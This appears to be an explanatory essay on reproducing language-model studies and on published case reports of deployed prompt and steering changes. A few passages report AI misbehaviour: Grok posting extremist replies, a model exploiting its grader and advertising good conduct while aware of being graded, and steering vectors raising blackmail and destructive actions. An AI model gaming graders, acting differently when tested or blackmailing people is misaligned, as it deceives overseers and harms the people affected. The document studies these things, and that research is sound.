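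Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at that setting. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best run and the worst. GPT-4o's median accuracy on 100 college mathematics questions was 69%. It got 44 questions right in all ten runs, 12 wrong in all ten, and 44 right in only some runs. It didn't write the same text in all ten runs for any question. The study's headline gap of up to 70% between best and worst possible performance counts every question that a model got right in some runs and wrong in others, so it doesn't mean that one run scored 70 points below another.

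All five models ran on servers that Atil and colleagues didn't control, so they could only guess at the cause of the variation. One clue was that the variation disappeared when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own chips without the usual speed optimizations.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the same prompt can produce different outputs. Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 10 and four copies of 0.04. If it starts with the 10, each step gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16 and then 10.16, which rounds to 10.2. If the sum is one token's logit, another token with a logit of 10.1 would rank above it in the first case and below it in the second.

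The same request can give different results because a server processes requests from different users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits long sums into pieces in a way that depends on that size, which a user can't see or control. People often blame the chip's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time, but a chip that does the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

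Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that the order in which it added numbers no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention routine.

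The slowdown has since shrunk, although estimates vary with the setup. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the fix within weeks, with a slowdown of about 34% according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured much larger slowdowns on models spread over four chips, where the repeatable modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Their own method keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch, and it takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They also found that changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

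Many studies can be repeated without producing identical text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends deciding first whether a study needs the same words or the same performance on the task. GPT-5, for example, doesn't let users set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran it three times on the same task. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, which is consistent enough for a claim about an average. Comparing a single steered reply with a single unsteered one requires the text itself to be repeatable, because a different batch could also have changed it.

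### A ranking and its audit

A study's conclusions might be stable even if its runs vary. Sarkar (2026) checked this on his own study in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*. Models had to read a prompt and list its parts, such as rules and conditions, each with an identifier. Software that checks prompts for errors would need the same list every time. Most of the parts already had explicit labels, so the models mainly had to copy them.

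Sarkar sent each prompt to a model two to five times and measured how much the lists overlapped:

overlap = identifiers in both lists / identifiers in either list

If one run lists a, b and c and another lists b, c and d, they share two of the four distinct items, so the overlap is 0.5. In 92 of the 127 combinations of model and prompt, the runs did not all agree.

He then ranked eight models by their average overlap and tested the ranking with a bootstrap. He drew a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, scored and ranked the models again on that set, and repeated this 10,000 times. The last column shows how often each model kept its place, excluding the few draws in which some models could not be scored.

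| Model | Prompts | Average overlap | Kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

Sarkar audited seven claims and assumptions and upheld only one, that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model tested. The ranking of the other models is uncertain. It is unclear which is the most consistent, because the top-ranked model completed only three prompts.

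Some of the others depended on choices he had not written down. He had measured certain prompts more than once and had to decide which measurement to use. Choosing the earliest measurement instead of the one with the largest budget changed four of the eight rows and lowered the share of combinations with perfect agreement from 27.6% to 20.5%. Another claim was about how many runs it takes for results to settle. The documentation described a tolerance relative to the average, while the code used a fixed one. Results settled before the last run in 80 of 98 combinations with the relative tolerance and in 50 with the fixed one.

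An earlier version of the study also reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The most likely cause was Sarkar's own software, which timed out after 60 seconds, too soon for some models that reason at length. He withdrew the claim. The study also found that consistency did not guarantee accuracy. The large Mistral model was slightly more consistent than the small one but found 84% of the labelled parts, compared with 94% for the small one.

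In August 2026, about ten weeks after the measurements, Sarkar tried to reach the eight models again. The provider had withdrawn four of them on the same day in July. Of the 15 models named anywhere in the study, ten were no longer available. Nobody can now repeat the runs as he made them, but the study is still partly reproducible because he had saved 293 raw outputs and could redo most of the analysis from them.

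Sarkar also tried to replicate the results on 19 real prompts without labels, using 11 models that the provider still offered. The average overlap was only 0.22. Four models appeared in both experiments in a broadly similar order, but four are too few to confirm a ranking. The evidence comes from one author and one specialized task, and he doesn't claim to know how common such problems are. The checks needed hardly any new data, and most prompt studies that rank models could run them.

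### Models that expire

A provider can change a model without changing its name. The old prompt still gets a plausible answer, so the change is harder to notice than a withdrawal, which produces an error message. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a well-known case from work by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Sarkar notes that he couldn't have told such a change from ordinary run-to-run variation. He also describes an audit of software engineering studies in which Angermeir and colleagues identified withdrawn models as the only obstacle to reproduction that is specific to commercial language models.

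Open weights solve this problem only for researchers who run the models themselves. All eight of Sarkar's models are open, so someone could download the four that disappeared and rerun the tests. But he had requested them by name through a company's service and couldn't verify which weights or settings had produced the answers he got.

Steering-vector studies can usually be repeated years later, because researchers have to run the weights on their own machines and anyone who keeps a copy can rerun the experiment. The exceptions are experiments on closed models, such as Anthropic's on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompt studies on downloaded weights remain repeatable for just as long, but prompt studies more often use hosted models, and the provider decides when to retire those.

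Publication rules do little to ensure that studies can be repeated. The NeurIPS author checklist, which Azizi and colleagues include in their steering paper, doesn't require authors to release code. It allows access to a hosted model as one way to make results reproducible, but this no longer works once the provider retires the model.

### What a second team needs to know

Repeating a steering experiment requires a record of what was done with the weights, as well as the weights themselves. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes its steering experiment well. The vector is a difference in means, read at the point where the reply begins and scaled to length 1. The researchers add it at layer 40 to every token, always pick the most probable token, and score the replies with the same judge as in the main evaluation. Reporting the scaling matters because, if the original vector had a length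 of 10, a strength of 1 would add a vector ten times as long without the scaling as with it.

The experiment also includes a run at strength zero, to detect differences between the researchers' copy of the model and the service that wrote the original replies. The paper attributes every difference between the steered outputs to the strength alone, which is correct only if the batch also stays the same. Repeating the run at strength zero in different batches would show how much the text changes without steering.

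*Identity as Attractor* (2026) records the exact revision of the weights, the software versions and the layer. Part of the experiment still went wrong because Gemma 2's chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking, has no place for a system prompt. The text went into the user's message instead, and the paper reports the steering results for Gemma as inconclusive.

De Martino, Broccia and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Prompting to Engineering* that a prompt's published wording may not be enough to repeat a study when the system prompt, conversation history, retrieved documents or hidden tool calls are missing. The table combines these recommendations with settings that affected results in earlier experiments.

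| | Prompt study | Steering study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, provider and date of each run | Exact revision of the weights and tokenizer |
| Input | System prompt, history, examples, retrieved text, tools and their outputs | The same, plus the chat template |
| Intervention | Full text of every prompt version | Contrast data, layer, tokens read, tokens changed, scaling and strength |
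| Generation | Temperature, other sampling settings, length limit | The same, plus software versions and numerical precision |
| Scoring | Rule for extracting answers, or the judge with its version and prompt | The same, plus a run at strength zero |

Anyone who needs to reproduce identical text must also record the cache state and how the server forms batches, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* advises. Prompting and steering studies should both keep all raw replies so that researchers can rescore them or correct the analysis after the model is no longer available.

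### Cards, archives and regression tests

Several proposals from 2026 would make such records routine. Caut and colleagues adapt the model card, a standard summary that developers publish with a trained model. Their prompt card keeps sections such as intended use and ethical considerations but drops those on training and evaluation data. It adds sections on the data in the prompt, the context, the prompt's structure and data security. One of their examples turns football statistics into a scout's report. The card explains how numbers become phrases and warns that clubs shouldn't use the reports for professional scouting, because the data cover only men in the 2017–18 Premier League.

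A prompt card contains information that is useful to anyone who wants to adapt the prompt and that the prompt file alone would not include. Caut and colleagues argue that cards will improve reproducibility but don't test this. A simple trial would give some teams a prompt with its card and others the prompt alone, then compare how closely each group reproduces the original results.

*PEDAL* (Kahveci, 2026) describes a platform for science education that makes prompts citable. The platform gives each published version of a prompt a DOI, a permanent identifier like those used for journal articles, and stores it with more than 24 fields of information, including the target model and settings. A citation therefore still leads to the right version after the prompt has been revised. The platform can't preserve the model, however, so it may become impossible to run an archived prompt as before.

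PEDAL's method for choosing the best version is weaker. The only judge is a language model, and Kahveci, PEDAL's only developer, acknowledges that he hasn't tested whether the judge scores consistently between runs. A version is labeled "Lab Preferred" if it has the highest average score and beats the first version at p < 0.1, a threshold he loosened because samples are small. If ten new versions were no better or worse than the first, about one would still differ from it at that level by chance.

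De Martino and colleagues offer a research agenda based on a workshop on prompts in software engineering. Six participants discussed current practice, obstacles and future directions in pairs, then reported to the whole group, and the organizers merged the notes into five themes. The organizers acknowledge that six people can't represent the field, so the agenda is better read as a list of ideas than as a consensus.

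Regression testing addresses expiry more directly than a card or a DOI does. A team reruns a fixed set of cases whenever the prompt, the context or the model changes, to see whether behavior that used to work still does. De Martino and colleagues leave open what should count as a regression when outputs vary anyway. One possible answer is to compare the new score with the range from repeated runs of the old model. If the old model scored between 78% and 82% in ten runs, a score of 70% from its replacement would be a reason for concern, but 80% would not. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* describes a similar precaution for single cases, in which a shortened prompt counts as working only if a second run gives the same result.

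## Case reports from deployed systems

Regression tests should catch a bad change before users see it. When they miss one, a company has to trace complaints back to a cause, and a few companies have published accounts of doing so. Most of these cases involve the system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation with its product.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users who tag its account on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that prepares the account's instructions and accidentally added old instructions. Grok then posted extremist replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the account off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

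xAI traced the cause with ablations, which here means removing instructions to see how the replies change. In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the company blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

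The method is sound, but the statement gives no rates and doesn't make clear whether each line was harmful alone or only in combination. xAI's explanation also claims more than such a test can show. It describes one line as telling Grok to "follow the tone and context" of the user, but the actual wording was "understand", so it is still a guess why this line would make Grok imitate people.

xAI had also changed Grok's prompt deliberately a day or two earlier. Fortune (2025) quotes a new instruction to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased. Another told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to this second instruction, which xAI removed on July 8, but xAI's own account doesn't blame it.

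xAI noticed the posts on the morning after the code update, which fits its explanation. However, both sets of instructions were active at that time, and they overlap in meaning. xAI could separate their effects by running the same threads under four prompts, with both sets, with only the old lines, with only the new ones, and with neither. If the extremist replies appeared only with both, removing either set would have prevented them.

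Musk gave a third explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". This fits xAI's account, because an instruction to match the tone of a post could make a model more compliant.

The New York Times measured the broader political effect by repeating questions to Grok as xAI revised its prompts. According to The Decoder, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right by July 11, but its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. The prompts therefore seem to have shifted answers on some topics much more than on others.

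About a week after the incident, xAI had to fix a related problem in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, which came from the previous model's bad replies. xAI edited the prompt again and published the change, and Willison (2025) picked out a new line that began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

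### A length limit in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle | March 26 | April 10 |
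| Length limit added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic added the length limit to make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested the prompt for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

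A drop this small is easy to miss. If a model solves 80% of 500 programming tasks, the standard error of its score is about 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.5 points, so a real loss of 3 points could be mistaken for noise. With ten times as many independent trials, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.8 points, and the loss is much easier to detect. A company that runs many tests will also see some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials.

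The prompt edit can account only for complaints from the last few days. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, six weeks before it added the length limit, and had dealt with the other two problems by the time the limit went live.

The reason a word limit would make code worse is less certain. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the model may have been using the text between tool calls to reason. If so, allowing it more hidden reasoning while keeping the limit should restore some of the lost quality. Anthropic also writes that the limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, and deleting one line at a time can't show which ones.

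One user, Stella Laurenzo, had tried to measure the decline from outside by analyzing 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) reports that the symptoms she described resemble those in Anthropic's account, though that account doesn't confirm all of her claims. An audit like this can establish that something changed over time, but the users' tasks may have changed too.

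### Goblins without the prompt

A prompt can also look like the whole cause of a habit when it is only part of it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt described as playful. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Per response, "goblin" was therefore about 78 times as common with the personality as without it:

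(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

When OpenAI examined the model's training, it found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. As these words became more common in training with the Nerdy prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion, so removing the prompt alone would probably not have solved the problem. Some of the model's own answers had then gone into later training data.

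OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had it but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, which is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good but less direct, because OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without that reward and counting how often it mentioned goblins.

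As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its programming agent, not to talk about goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone could compare the two versions, but it gives no figures for how well the instruction worked.

### Missing comparisons and missing successes

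No company in these accounts kept a randomly chosen group of users on the old prompt, so a change in complaints could have come from the edit, other changes to the product, or changes in what users requested. Ablations partly make up for this because they hold the model and inputs fixed, but they cover only the inputs the company thinks to test. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt and to release riskier changes gradually. A gradual release could provide the missing comparison group if Anthropic chose the early users at random.

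We also can't use published failures to estimate how often prompt edits fail. Suppose two companies each report one harmful edit in a year. If one made ten edits and the other a thousand, their failure rates are 10% and 0.1%. Companies rarely publish how many edits they make, and they are much more likely to explain an edit publicly if it causes a scandal than if it works.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. Scores on coding tests did not fall, according to *Prompts are the new legacy code* by Upsun, a cloud hosting company. Upsun then cut about 80% of the prompt for its own code-review agent. It reports the same quality at less than half the cost, with reviews finishing about 25% faster.

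Upsun's evidence for equal quality is a set of only 25 handwritten cases. The short prompt at first failed some cases that the old one had passed. Upsun found that five of these failures were false alarms, which the old prompt had avoided only because it contained a phrase that matched those cases, so Upsun dropped those cases from the test. The diagnosis is reasonable, but dropping cases that the new prompt fails will always make it look better, so a fresh set would be a fairer test. Upsun also replaced four specialized reviewers with one, so the savings can't all be credited to the shorter prompt.

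### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known public trial of a concept intervention was a demonstration, not a product. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let anyone talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had made the change themselves, so nobody had to trace the cause of the model's behavior.

The model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024) asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate".

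Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* contrasts the method with prompting and fine-tuning and calls it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This precise change had a broad effect on the replies, and the Golden Gate Bridge appeared in answers to most questions whether or not it was relevant. Anthropic warned users that the model might behave in unexpected, "even jarring" ways. The demonstration gave good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes about. It did not measure the effect on the model's other abilities, and Anthropic's later study of off-target effects used different features.

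### Steering as a test before release

Laboratories now use steering to study models before release, when side effects don't reach customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, details an example from June 2026. During training on programming tasks, the model often seemed to represent that its work would be graded, usually without mentioning it. Anthropic wanted to know whether this affected how the model wrote.

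The researchers made vectors from short phrases that did or didn't mention grading, then steered the model away from the idea of grading, weakly enough that output quality barely changed. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct, or declare that it was following instructions. The reward it received for its behavior also fell, most with the vector aimed most specifically at exploiting a grader. The content of its solutions seemed to change much less than their presentation.

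The result gives some support to the natural-use claim because the researchers weakened an idea that was already active. But the experiment had only one unrelated control direction, made from two sentences about a train. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became less common, but the measured awareness of a grader fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have encouraged the habits. Anthropic cautions that the tests used a somewhat different version of the model and that results could have differed on the final one.

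The researchers had also looked for this idea with sparse autoencoders but did not find it. They suspect that it is too complex for the dictionary they used or for their way of labeling features. They had more success with contrasting phrases. They also used contrasting phrases to reduce the model's awareness of being tested, which had only a limited effect on its behavior.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering the model with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions reduced them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "desperate" vector had increased blackmail and the "calm" vector had reduced it. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and emotions differ, but they are a reason not to assume that pleasant emotions make a model safer.

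### Why products still rely on prompts

There is little public evidence that any commercial product relies on activation steering. The nearest case is Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, the company announced hidden safeguards that would make it less effective at helping to develop competing frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods and estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Because the card listed steering vectors as only one of several options, it is unclear whether any customer received a steered reply.

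Researchers objected that users would not know when the model was holding back. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologized and replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said it had chosen hidden safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and ship them sooner, while visible ones take longer to get right because people can probe them (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The researchers objected to the secrecy, so their objection would have applied equally to a hidden prompt. A company could use steering vectors elsewhere without announcing it, so the lack of other reports is weak evidence that nobody does.

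A business that builds on another company's hosted model can edit the prompt but usually can't access its activations. Even a laboratory that can do both may prefer to edit the prompt because it is faster. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's abilities and dangers, told Fortune that editing a system prompt can change a model's behavior quickly without a full update. When tests showed that a new model had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem through the system prompt of its chat application while it worked on a fix in training.

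Building a vector is probably less of an obstacle for the laboratories than it used to be. In one example of everyday work in the June system card, Claude wrote the tools for making new steering vectors, ran the experiment and reported graded results. Testing what else a vector changes still takes work, but the length limit in Claude Code shows that a sentence in a prompt needs such testing too.

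Prompts are also easier to review than steering vectors. A reader of the public Codex prompt could find the line about goblins and understand what it was for, and a programmer could delete it and compare the results. Publishing a steering vector would let people with the model's weights repeat the intervention, but most readers couldn't tell from its thousands of numbers what it was supposed to do.
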